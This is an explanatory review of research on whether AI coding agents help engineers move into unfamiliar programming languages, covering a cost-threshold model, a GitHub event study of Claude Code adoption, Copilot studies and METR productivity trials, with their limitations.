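An engineer who knows no Rust can have an agent write it for her, but she has to explain what she wants, check the result and pay for the agent. Whether that makes sense depends on how much the project is worth. Quispe and Xu model this choice mathematically for one developer considering a project in a given language. Their model gives the minimum project values at which working alone, using a chat or completion tool, and delegating to an agent each become worthwhile.

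### Skill, ability and three ways of working

The model separates two kinds of competence. Language-specific skill, $s$, measures how well an engineer writes code in one language, on a scale from 0 to 1. General ability, $a$, covers specifying a task, breaking it into parts and verifying the result, and is the same in every language. The payments engineer with ten years of Python might have an $s$ of 0.9 in Python and 0.1 in Rust.

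If she works alone, she gets the value of the project, $\omega$, plus what her own skill contributes. That contribution is $s\mu$, where $\mu$ is her expected "match", meaning how productive she thinks her skill in this language will be. She pays an activation cost, $b$, to get started. She is also unsure about her match, and because she dislikes risk, this uncertainty counts as a further cost. It rises with her risk aversion, $\rho$, and falls with the precision of her belief, $\pi$ (one divided by the variance, not the number 3.14). The project is worth doing alone if $\omega$ is at least

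$$T^S = b - s\mu + \frac{\rho s^2}{2\pi}$$

A chat tool changes this by $\gamma s - r_C$, where $\gamma$ is how much the tool helps and $r_C$ is the effort of asking it questions and fitting its answers into the project. The more of the language she already knows, the more help she gets.

If she delegates, the agent carries out a share $\lambda$ of the work and she does the rest. The agent contributes $\lambda a z$, where $z$ is its competence. Because $z$ is multiplied by $a$, someone with no general ability gets nothing from even the best agent. She pays a verification cost, $\kappa$, and a compute cost, $r_D$, and she bears the risk of errors that remain, whose variance is $\sigma_D^2$. Delegation pays if $\omega$ is at least

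$$T^D = b + \kappa + r_D - \lambda a z - (1-\lambda)s\mu + \frac{\rho\,\sigma_D^2}{2} + \frac{\rho(1-\lambda)^2 s^2}{2\pi}$$

Quispe and Xu assume that verification takes less effort for more able developers, and that it never takes more effort in a familiar language than in an unfamiliar one. Under these assumptions, the effort could be equal in both, so a Rust novice could check Rust as easily as an expert. But students who knew C misread Java code that looked familiar, which suggests that a novice often can't.

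### A Rust project in numbers

The values in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $b$ | activation cost | 5 |
| $s$ | her skill in Rust | 0.1 |
| $\mu$ | expected match | 5 |
| $\rho$ | risk aversion | 1 |
| $\pi$ | precision of her belief about the match | 1 |
| $\lambda$ | agent's share of the work | 0.8 |
| $a$ | general ability | 1 |
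| $z$ | agent's competence | 4 |
| $\kappa$ | verification cost | 0.8 |
| $r_D$ | compute cost | 0.2 |
| $\sigma_D^2$ | variance of remaining errors | 0.5 |

Working alone, she needs a project worth at least

$$T^S = 5 - 0.5 + 0.005 = 4.505$$

With an agent, she needs one worth at least

$$T^D = 5 + 0.8 + 0.2 - 3.2 - 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.0002 \approx 2.95$$

A project valued at 4 is worth doing only with an agent, while a project valued at 6 was already worth doing and a project valued at 2 still isn't. Quispe and Xu call the range between the two thresholds the activation band. The band matters more when more projects fall inside it. If the values of possible Rust projects were spread evenly from 0 to 10, an agent would raise the share worth doing from about 55% to about 71%.

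An employer that has already decided to move to Rust probably has projects well above both thresholds, which would be worth doing even without the agent. Delegating still increases the net benefit of each project by 1.555, the difference between the thresholds. The engineer should therefore delegate the project worth 6 as well, even though she could have justified writing it herself.

The gain comes from the agent doing 80% of the execution and being far more productive in Rust than she is, which adds 2.8. Verification and compute subtract 1.0, and the extra risk subtracts about 0.245. The activation cost is 5 with or without the agent. Assuming no reduction may be too pessimistic, since an agent can install a compiler and set up a project, and if $b$ includes a Rust course, she might be able to skip some of it.

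If the verification cost rises from 0.8 to 2.4, the delegation threshold rises to 4.55, just above the solo threshold, and the gain disappears. Delegation breaks even at a verification cost of about 2.355. The same engineer with the same agent could therefore find delegation worthwhile for an internal report that she can compare with last month's figures, but not for a payment service where she would have to examine every rule. Translating an existing program should also have a low verification cost.

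Halving her general ability to 0.5 also puts the threshold at 4.55, even if checking takes her no more effort than before. Halving the agent's competence to 2 has the same effect. Quispe and Xu use the effect of agent competence to explain why the open-source agents of 2023 didn't lead programmers to enter new languages. In late 2023, the best model solved 1.96% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench, and by May 2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was above 70%.

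With the original values, she would still write Python herself. If her Python skill is 0.9 and everything else stays the same, the solo threshold is about 0.9 and the delegation threshold is about 2.2. But if the agent's competence rises from 4 to 6, the delegation threshold falls to about 0.6, so she should delegate her Python too. Engineers at the companies that build agents seem to have reached that point in 2026.

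### Whether the model is fair to chat tools

Suppose a chat tool has a $\gamma$ of 2 and an interaction cost of 0.3. In Python, she gains 1.5 from it (1.8 − 0.3), but in Rust she loses 0.1 (0.2 − 0.3) because she spends more effort on the tool's answers than they save her. She is better off not using it in Rust, so her threshold for a Rust project stays at 4.505. An agent can lower that threshold because its contribution doesn't depend on her skill in Rust.

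Quispe and Xu assume this difference rather than deriving it from anything more basic. In their account, a chat tool never helps enough in an unfamiliar language to outweigh the effort of using it, because the developer needs to know some of the language to use the tool's code. This is plausible for someone who pastes in a Rust function and gets a page of compiler errors about ownership.

But a good enough chat tool would make the assumption false without doing any of the work. With a $\gamma$ of 4, the same chat tool would give her a gain of 0.1 in Rust and lower her threshold to 4.405.

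AI tools also probably don't help programmers in proportion to their skill. The data scientist who didn't know what SAS calls its charting procedure could have got more from a chat tool than a SAS expert would. Even completion tools were useful for unfamiliar tasks. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using GitHub's tool, found that they used it to explore when a task was new to them, often by describing what they wanted in a comment.

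*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), which Kevin Xu co-wrote, provides more direct evidence against the assumption. GitHub gave Copilot free to developers whose projects ranked above a cutoff, and the paper compares developers just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be much alike, so a difference between them probably comes from the free access. Those who qualified increased their cumulative exposure to new programming languages by 21.79% relative to the baseline. Frank Nagle, another co-author, described this to MIT Sloan as "low-cost experimentation".

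An effect that large is hard to believe. Qualifying raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot by only about 6 percentage points, so an average rise of 22% seems to require very large changes in a small group. Exposure to a language is also a looser standard than delivering software in it. Still, the result is some evidence that completion tools can help developers enter new languages.

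It would be easier to defend the milder assumption that chat tools lower the threshold a little and agents lower it a lot. Most of the argument would still hold, because with the better chat tool, projects worth between 2.95 and 4.405 would be feasible only with an agent, and that range is nearly as wide as before.

### Why experts may refuse to switch

The idea that switching to a new technology sets people back, experts most of all, is much older than coding agents. In the model in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996), experts refuse to switch because they would lose too much know-how. Less skilled people have less to lose, so they may switch repeatedly and can eventually overtake the experts.

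Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, simulated a version of this model. In one of their cases, the new technology is 30% more productive for anyone who knows both technologies equally well. A person who has mastered the old technology produces 0.70 and would drop to 0.585 immediately after switching. A person with a poor grasp of the old technology produces 0.30 and would rise to 0.325. If both look only at the coming period, the expert stays and the less skilled person switches.

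That conclusion holds only if people are impatient. Karp and Lee show that people who care enough about the future are never overtaken in this way, and that more patient people tend to upgrade more often because they accept a temporary loss for a later gain. An employer that judges a move to Rust by the next quarter's output may keep its best Python engineers on Python, but it would retrain them if it planned several years ahead.

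Quispe and Xu argue that an agent faces this barrier in the developer's place. In the expert's case, the drop after switching would be much smaller if an agent already knew the new technology. But their formulas omit the loss that Jovanovic and Nyarko describe. The threshold for Rust depends on her skill in Rust but not in Python, and taking on a Rust project doesn't stop her from using Python in the same month. These assumptions fit an open-source developer who adds a language to the ones she already has. But the payments engineer's company is replacing Python, so some of her knowledge will no longer be useful there, even if an agent writes the Rust.

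The split between $s$ and $a$ draws on the idea of task-specific skill in *Task-Specific Human Capital* (Gibbons and Waldman, 2004). *How general is human capital?* tests this idea with data on occupations and wages. It finds that skills are more portable than earlier work had suggested. It also finds that people tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, and more so as they gain experience, as one would expect if experts have more to lose. However, changing from Python to Rust is a much smaller step than changing occupation.

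The model has no separate term for knowledge of the employer's business, which fits neither $s$ nor $a$ well. The engineer's understanding of refunds is useful in any language, so it can't be part of $s$. It fits poorly in $a$ because general ability is useful at any employer, while her knowledge of this company's refund rules would be much less useful elsewhere. A contractor might be just as good at specifying and checking software in general and still give the agent worse instructions about refunds. This knowledge is one of the main reasons for a company to retrain its own engineers instead of hiring Rust programmers.

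Agents could also change who is most likely to enter a new language. In the model, the expected number of new languages is the number a developer doesn't know multiplied by the chance that an agent makes each one accessible. If there are 20 languages and the chance is 5%, someone who knows 2 would be expected to enter 0.9 new ones, and someone who knows 8 would be expected to enter 0.6. The chance rises with general ability, so able specialists, including many experienced engineers, should add the most languages. In Quispe and Xu's GitHub data, specialists did take up more new languages than generalists with similar activity, though partly because specialists have more languages left to try.

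### Maintenance and other people's costs

The thresholds compare a project's value with the cost of delivering it, with no separate term for maintenance. If maintenance cost the same whether an engineer or an agent wrote the code, the company could subtract it from the project's value and the comparison would be unaffected. But an engineer who wrote the Rust herself can probably repair it faster than one who only directed an agent. In the example, an extra 1.555 in maintenance over the life of the delegated code would cancel the whole advantage of delegating. Agents can do maintenance too, so the extra cost may be small for routine changes and large when the agent misdiagnoses a failure.

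Verification time here also includes only the developer's own. On a team, an engineer who can't judge the Rust code may pass it to a colleague who can, and she doesn't count the colleague's time when deciding whether to delegate. Delegation could then be expensive for the company even when it takes little of her time.

The worker's interests can also conflict with her employer's over how carefully she checks. Quispe and Xu treat verification as a fixed cost, whereas *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) lets workers choose how much of it to do. In its example, a worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12. Suppose the effort of doing the task is equivalent to a loss of 2.5 for her. By the paper's formulas, doing it herself is then worth 2.0 to her,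 and handing it to the AI unchecked is worth 3.1. If she is poor at finding errors, she has good reason to delegate without checking, and the value to her employer falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

A worker who is good at finding errors would choose to check, and with one plausible setting the employer's value rises to about 8.5. Huang and colleagues show that a very small difference in checking ability can make a worker switch from one way of working to another. In this model, workers who don't check make that choice because they bear less of the damage than the employer does, not because they are lazy or mistaken about the AI. For example, a faulty refund rule might lead to an awkward meeting for an engineer but thousands of refunds for her company.

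### The value of learning the language

The developer in the model weighs one project at a time, so she never writes code by hand just to be better at it next year. In an extension, Quispe and Xu let her learn how good a match the language is by working with the agent. In the example, raising the precision of her belief from 1 to 4 lowers the solo threshold only from 4.505 to 4.501. She would have a better idea of how productive her Rust skill $s$ is, but $s$ would still be 0.1.

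Skill itself could be worth a lot more. Suppose writing ten Rust projects by hand would raise her $s$ to 0.9. She would give up at most 1.555 per project compared with delegating, or about 15.5 in total. She could then write Rust alone at a threshold of about 0.9 and save about 2.05 per project, recovering the loss within eight more projects. If the agent's competence were 6 instead of 4, practising by hand would cost up to 31.5, which could take about 40 further projects to recover. Better agents therefore weaken the financial case for learning the language, although these figures omit the time she would save on checking once she could read Rust well.

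*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this investment: a less skilled worker who does part of the work produces less now but becomes more skilled later. In the model, her learning depends on the AI's reliability multiplied by its failure rate. That product is 0.25 for an AI that works half the time and about 0.01 for one that works 99% of the time, so she would learn very little alongside an agent that almost never fails. This is an assumption about how people learn, and an engineer might well also learn by studying an agent's correct code.

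Skills can also fade. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) describes how a skill drifts towards a default level when a worker stops using it, with the outcome depending on her initial skill and reliance on AI. If agents write the payments engineer's new system in Rust and she no longer works on the old one in Python, she could lose some of her fluency in Python before she gains any in Rust.

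## Whether developers with AI tools work in more languages

Quispe and Xu argue in their model that coding agents make it easier to start working in a new language. If so, developers who start using an agent should soon publish code in more languages. They tested this on the public GitHub records of 5,346 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of languages jumped in the month developers first used Claude Code, then fell back over the following months. Part of the jump may come from how the study measures adoption, and from developers installing the tool because they were starting something new.

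### Comparing early and later adopters

When Claude Code makes a commit (a saved set of changes to a project), it adds a line naming Claude as co-author. Quispe and Xu collected 7.8 million of these commits and used the date of each developer's first one as the date she adopted the tool. In their final sample, 2,813 developers adopted it between April and September 2025, and 2,533 between October 2025 and January 2026. Everyone in the sample made at least five commits with Claude. They excluded 214 developers whose commits showed earlier use of another agent.

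GitHub doesn't record the language of a commit, so some researchers use the project's main language. A developer who edits the Python part of a mostly TypeScript project then counts as working in TypeScript. Quispe and Xu instead listed the 57 million files that the developers' commits had changed and identified each file's language from its name. They ignored formats such as Markdown that aren't programming languages.

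They then ran an event study, which lines people up by the date of an event and compares them with people who haven't reached it yet. Suppose one developer adopted Claude Code in June 2025 and another in November. Between April and June, the first went from using one language a month to four, and the second from one to two. The estimated effect in the adoption month is the first developer's increase of three minus the second's increase of one, or two languages. The comparison starts two months before adoption because people may try the tool privately before their first public commit with it. The published estimates average these comparisons across all the developers for each month after adoption.

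This comparison is valid only if, without the tools, the early adopters would have changed in the same way as the later ones. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups' monthly language counts moved together in the year before adoption, except in the final month. Quispe and Xu repeated the analysis with false adoption dates, set twelve months before the real ones, and found no effect.

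### The jump and how long it lasted

Before adopting the tools, the early adopters worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month and started using 0.3 new ones. The table shows the estimated increases.

| | Adoption month | One month later | Two months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active languages, all commits | 2.53 | 1.23 | 0.69 |
| Active languages, leaving out those in the first Claude commit | 1.58 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
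| Active languages, leaving out all commits marked as Claude's | 1.66 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| New languages, all commits | 1.19 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| New languages, leaving out those in the first Claude commit | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| New languages, leaving out all commits marked as Claude's | 0.72 | 0.05 | −0.08 |

The second and fifth rows correct for circularity. A developer's adoption date is the date of their first Claude commit, and 77% of these first commits contain code in at least one programming language, so adoption itself raises the language count. Quispe and Xu therefore removed the languages in that commit from each developer's whole record, and about two thirds of the rise in new languages remained.

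When they deleted every commit marked as Claude's, about two thirds of the rise in active languages remained in the adoption month, but only about two fifths after two months. They suggest that developers were editing and extending the agent's code themselves. But the mark shows only that Claude made the commit. If the payments engineer has Claude Code write a Rust function and then commits it herself, the commit may carry no mark. Developers can also remove the mark, and code suggested by a completion tool never has one. The unmarked commits therefore contain an unknown amount of AI-written code.

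The rise in active languages faded towards zero over the following months. The later estimates are very uncertain because the comparison developers were adopting the tool too, so fewer and fewer early adopters could be compared with developers who hadn't. The estimate for five months after adoption uses 680 developers, and the one for seven months uses 37.

Developers may still be able to work in the new languages after the count falls. Someone who finishes a small Rust program in June may have no reason to use Rust in August. But the payments engineer's employer needs her to work in Rust every month for years, and a burst of activity around the time developers adopt AI tools is weak evidence that she could.

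The total number of languages each developer had ever used was 1.6 above the comparison group in the adoption month and 2.1 above it two months later. Early adopters were already adding languages faster than the others before they adopted the tool, so Quispe and Xu don't treat this estimate as reliable. The estimate also fits poorly with the figures for new languages, which add up to only about 0.1 over those two months.

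### More languages or more public work

The starting average of 0.9 languages is low because it includes months in which a developer published nothing. Before they used Claude Code, the early adopters averaged 2.9 languages in months when they published any code in a programming language. The adoption month always includes public work because a public commit defines it.

This could account for much of the jump. Adding the estimated 2.5 to the earlier average of 0.9 gives about 3.4 languages in the adoption month, which is not far above 2.9. The comparison is rough and probably understates the difference, because frequent contributors, who may use more languages, have more weight in the 2.9, and some developers may have published no code in a programming language in their adoption month. Still, an increase from 2.9 to 3.4 would be much smaller than one from 0.9 to 3.4.

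The test with false dates doesn't rule this out, because a date twelve months earlier would often fall in a month without any public work, while the real adoption month must include some. A better test would compare the adoption month with an earlier month in which the same developer returned to GitHub or started a project.

Quispe and Xu checked whether the result depended on developers who rarely published anything. Among the 1,425 who had been active in at least half of the months before adoption, active languages still rose by 2.1, and new languages rose by 0.7, compared with 1.2 for the full sample. Becoming active again can explain less of the increase for these developers. They are a better guide to experienced engineers than developers who rarely published, so 0.7 is probably the more useful figure for new languages.

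In the adoption month, developers' public commits also rose by 35, from about 11 a month, and the number of public projects they contributed to rose by 1.5, from 0.9. Languages per commit rose slightly that month, but the effect was gone a month later. Quispe and Xu conclude that the longer-lasting part of the rise in languages comes from developers doing more work across more languages, rather than from each piece of work becoming more varied. That would still be a gain if agents caused the extra work, but a developer who suddenly had more free time could produce the same pattern.

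### Why developers installed the tool

Suppose the payments engineer decides in May to build a small program in Rust and installs Claude Code in June to help her. Her GitHub record will show a new tool and a new language in the same month, whether or not she would have built the program without the agent. If she would have dropped the idea, the agent extended what she could deliver. But she might have learned enough Rust to build it anyway, in which case the agent may have saved her weeks of work, but her language count would have risen without it.

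Some developers seem to have adopted the tool because of a new project. Activity was already rising in the month before adoption, when the language count was 0.37 higher than expected. Quispe and Xu attribute this mainly to people trying Claude Code before their first public commit with it, but acknowledge that a new project could also explain it. They present their results as associations, not as proof that the agent caused the change.

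To separate the two explanations, researchers would need some developers to get the tool for reasons unrelated to their plans. Quispe and Xu suggest using price changes, or free access that reached some regions before others. An employer could also choose at random which teams get an agent first.

The sample also differs from a workforce that has to retrain. These developers chose the tool, kept using it and mostly chose their own public projects. A company that moves its payment system to Rust has to retrain even engineers who dislike agents or have no interest in Rust, and those engineers can't switch to an easier project when the work gets difficult.

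Both researchers have ties to companies that sell AI coding tools. Xu works at GitHub, and Quispe was a research associate at Microsoft–GitHub in summer 2026. GitHub has an interest in showing that agents let developers do more, although Xu and Quispe say in the paper that new projects may explain the result.

### New languages and narrow specialists

A language counts as new in this study if it hasn't appeared in the developer's public record since January 2024. If the payments engineer wrote Java for years before that, Java would still count as new when she wrote her first Java file in 2025. So would a language she uses every day in her employer's private code. The private-code case could be common, since Hoffmann and colleagues found in their study of Copilot that 45.5% of use fell in weeks when the developer did no public work.

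A single file can add a language to a developer's count, and GitHub's classification includes some languages that engineers use only to build or start a program. If an agent sets up a Python project with a Dockerfile, a Makefile and a shell script, the developer may gain three languages besides Python, which few employers would call retraining. The researchers' measure of how evenly work was spread across languages did rise, which suggests that some additions were larger. But that measure is also zero in months without public code, so it has the same problem as the language count.

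According to the model, developers who know few languages should add the most new ones, because they have more left to try. Quispe and Xu tested this by dividing the developers into a more active and a less active half by number of commits before adoption. Within each half, they compared specialists, who had used relatively few languages, with generalists. In the more active half, new languages rose by 0.98 for specialists and 0.30 for generalists. In the less active half, they rose by 2.39 and 1.02. Quispe and Xu argue that a general burst of activity would not have produced such a gap between specialists and generalists.

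The result for the less active half is hard to interpret. Its specialists had averaged 0.07 languages a month, or one language in one month out of fourteen. Many of them may have been experienced engineers whose work was private, so almost anything they published would have counted as new. The threefold gap in the more active half is better evidence, because its specialists had a fuller record, averaging 0.75 languages a month. Even there, the specialists may have published less than the generalists, since splitting people into two halves only roughly equalizes their activity.

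If the gap is real, it is encouraging for employers. Narrow specialists began the most new languages, and they are the engineers who might seem hardest to move to a new language, such as someone who has spent ten years in Python. However, they were free to keep using their old language and did not have to reach any particular standard in the new one.

### The earlier evidence from Copilot

Hoffmann and colleagues can better explain why developers got the tool, because developers received free Copilot based on a ranking they couldn't see. But their estimate for languages has other problems.

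The rise of nearly 22% in exposure to new languages amounts to between one and two languages. In the simplest comparison, developers who qualified for free access had encountered 1.75 more languages, from a baseline of 9.2. After adjusting for differences such as account age, the increase was 1.15, from a baseline of 5.1. The researchers didn't observe the code developers wrote.

Few additional developers tried Copilot because it was free. If the whole increase came from them, each would have had to encounter 19 to 29 more languages. Others may have used Copilot more because it was free, but average use rose by only about seven days over the year, which seems too little to have had such a large effect.

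Another check suggests that the main estimates are too high. Hoffmann and colleagues first estimated that free access raised coding as a share of developers' activity by 5.4 percentage points. When they compared how the two groups changed after Copilot's release, the increase was between 0.4 and 0.8 points. This check covered coding, not languages, but if the estimate for languages shrank by the same proportion, little of the 22% would be left.

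The researchers also put a dollar value on the new languages by weighting each one by the median salary of developers who reported using it in a 2023 Stack Overflow survey. By this measure, developers with free access had encountered languages whose users earned 1.41% more, which is $1,683 a year on a salary of $119,371. The researchers subtracted $120 for a year of Copilot and multiplied by 300,000 developers to get roughly $468 million a year.

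In *Beyond Productivity*, LaMontagne describes the $1,683 as a possible gain for developers who use tools like Copilot to learn languages. The study didn't measure whether anyone had learned one, and nobody in it is known to have earned more. The calculation assumes that someone who has encountered a language could earn what its regular users earn, but those users may be paid more because they have more experience or live in richer countries. The figure is therefore not a sound estimate of what retraining an engineer is worth to an employer.

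### New combinations of libraries

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti et al. (2026) examined whether Python developers who used AI began to combine libraries in new ways, a smaller step than changing languages. A developer who had only built websites might, for example, add a library for drawing charts. Help with unfamiliar libraries could remove some of the work of changing languages.

The researchers first had to work out which code came from AI. They took Python functions that people had written in 2018, before capable AI tools existed, and had one AI model describe each function in English. A second model then wrote a new function from the description. The researchers trained a program on both versions to recognise AI-written code, and applied it to contributions that about 160,000 developers in six countries made from 2019 to 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated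 29% of new Python functions in the United States.

Daniotti et al. compared each US developer's work across quarters, controlling for changes that affected everyone. An increase from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits and 2.7% more new combinations of libraries. The increase in new combinations changed little when they counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, so obscure packages don't explain it. Errors in recognising AI-written code probably make both estimates too low.

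Nearly all of the gains went to senior developers, even though newcomers used AI for more of their code. The researchers suggest that senior developers understand AI-written code and find its mistakes faster. Ye's study of Copilot also found that most of the gain went to developers who had been on GitHub longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found larger changes among people with newer accounts, but everyone in their sample helped run a popular project, so few can have been beginners. These results give employers no reason to expect experienced engineers to benefit less than others.

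Comparing a developer with herself removes fixed differences such as talent, but starting an unfamiliar project may still lead her both to use more AI and to need new libraries. The study covers only Python, so it can't show whether anyone moved to another language, and its data end before coding agents became widely available.

### Why these counts can't show learning

All three studies rely on developers' activity on GitHub, which looks the same whether or not the developer understands the code. The unmarked commits in the Claude Code study come closest to evidence of learning, because some developers probably edited the new code by hand. But editing a line an agent wrote takes much less knowledge than writing the program, and some of the unmarked code also came from AI.

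Continuing to use a language wouldn't show that an engineer had learned it either, because they could publish Rust every month for two years and delegate all of it to an AI tool. Quispe and Xu note that separating delegation from learning would require following developers for longer and finding out who wrote which code. In *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, Eastwood reports a related concern from Frank Nagle, one of the researchers on the Copilot study. Nagle points out that schools still teach arithmetic to children who will have calculators, because more advanced mathematics depends on it.

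To measure learning, researchers could ask developers who had published Rust code written with Claude Code to fix a bug in a short Rust program without AI. They could give the same task to similar developers who had never used Rust. If the first group did no better, months of publishing Rust with Claude Code would have taught them little they could use on their own.

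## Whether AI tools make experienced engineers faster

An engineer who can publish code in more languages doesn't necessarily work faster. AI saves her time writing code, but she spends time giving it instructions, waiting and fixing mistakes, and it's hard for her to judge whether she saves time overall. Researchers have therefore run trials that randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks. Most participants in these trials worked in technology they already knew, so the results apply only indirectly to an engineer who is changing languages.

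### METR's 2025 trial

In the best-known trial, experienced developers were slower with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues studied 16 developers for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

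Across 246 tasks in METR's study, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been tiny or very large. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A developer who spent two hours on a task with AI would typically have thought it would take two and a half hours without it. By METR's estimate, it would have taken about an hour and 40 minutes.

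The trial is weak evidence about delegating whole tasks to an agent. Cursor already included an agent, but *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that its abilities were limited and that the developers worked with it interactively instead of leaving it to finish a task. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code it generated and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code. More than half had never used Cursor before the study.

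Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. A developer with five years in a project already knows which file to change and what the reviewers will object to, so she has little to gain from AI and will notice many of its mistakes. The payments engineer knows her Python system this well but not Rust, where working by hand would be slow.

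### The 2026 update

METR started a second trial in August 2025. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results mainly to explain why the design no longer worked.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
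| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR (2026) considers the figures unreliable and probably too low, because the developers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. A growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial, which probably contributed to the refusals.

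Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If she submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will show no saving.

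Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some couldn't say how long each task had taken. If an engineer spends an hour supervising three agents on separate tasks, she could reasonably report either an hour or 20 minutes for each task.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected to be much shorter with AI. The developers therefore seem to have been somewhat able to predict which tasks AI would help with, which makes it more likely that the withheld tasks would have raised the average. METR believes that AI was saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much.

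### Transcripts, surveys and a fixed task

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work by hand. These estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time the staff actually spent, depending on the person.

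METR treats those figures as a rough upper limit. Staff wouldn't have done some of the work without AI, and the model's estimates were mostly higher than people's when METR compared them. The figures also leave out work done without Claude Code. In METR's example, someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall.

The person with the highest figure ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. A trial that assigns one task at a time could miss any gain from running several agents at once, although some of the extra tasks may not be worth much.

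Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex. On 8% of the days they worked in the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours to write by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% figure is only two days out of 101, and Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved.

Survey respondents also report large gains. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their AI use between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. An engineer can build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but it may still be of little use. METR's staff, who knew about the misjudgments in the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

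METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the newest experiment, avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Every participant used AI, so the experiment can't show how much time either model saves over working without it. But if a change of model can nearly halve the time needed, a trial from early 2025 is a poor guide to the tools engineers use now.

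### Experienced developers who were new to Java

*Echoes of AI* comes closer to the situation of an engineer who has to retrain. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers, nearly all of them professional developers, to add a feature to a small Java web application built with the Spring Boot framework. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter for those who used AI. The AI users worked in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly with Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an agent.

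In this part of the study, Borg and colleagues gave AI to people who liked working with it instead of assigning it at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The AI group included slightly more Java beginners, which should have made it slower, if anything. But only about a third of the people assigned to each group submitted a working solution, so the comparison leaves out anyone who got stuck and gave up.

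Borg and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate the effect of AI from that of Java skill. They estimated that AI saved habitual users about 56% of their time on the task. Advanced Java skill was associated with a time saving of only 21% compared with beginner skill, and that estimate was so uncertain that advanced developers could have been slower. AI may therefore have mattered more than knowing the language on a task of a few hours in a small application, but work on a large payment system would require more of that knowledge.

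Participants described starting in unfamiliar technology. One had 30 years' experience but hadn't written Java for 15 years and had never used Spring Boot. They finished in four and a half hours with Cursor and hardly edited the code by hand, but had to keep telling the AI to follow current practice. Their long experience with other frameworks helped them recognise poor code and dead ends. Another, who had last used Java professionally in 2011, named constructs from languages they knew and had Copilot translate them. Two participants used AI only to learn their way around, then wrote all the new code themselves.

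Participants without AI reported doing more reading. A .NET developer spent most of the time finding out how the framework and its tests worked, "reading one StackOverflow page after another". One advanced Java developer, who had last used a much older version, studied for 12 to 16 hours before starting the task, which took about 13 hours. Borg and colleagues left the study time out of the completion time, although an employer would have had to pay for it.

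Setting up the necessary software came up 25 times in the comments, only once from someone using AI. People without AI outnumbered those with it by almost three to one, but that alone wouldn't explain the difference. AI may therefore save an engineer much of the tedious setup work when she moves to a new framework.

### Speed in unfamiliar technology

An employer planning a move to Rust has to make two comparisons. The invented figures below show how many hours a typical task might take the payments engineer.

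| | Without AI | With an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python, which she knows | 10 | 8 |
| Rust, which she doesn't | 30 | 12 |

A trial in Rust would find that the agent cuts her time by 60%. But the employer's ramp-up cost depends on how much slower she is in Rust than in Python. Without AI, a Rust task takes her three times as long as a Python task. With the agent in both languages, it takes one and a half times as long. The agent removes most of the slowdown from changing languages, but she still delivers a third fewer tasks than she would using the agent in Python. To measure this, researchers would have to test the same engineers in both languages, with and without AI.

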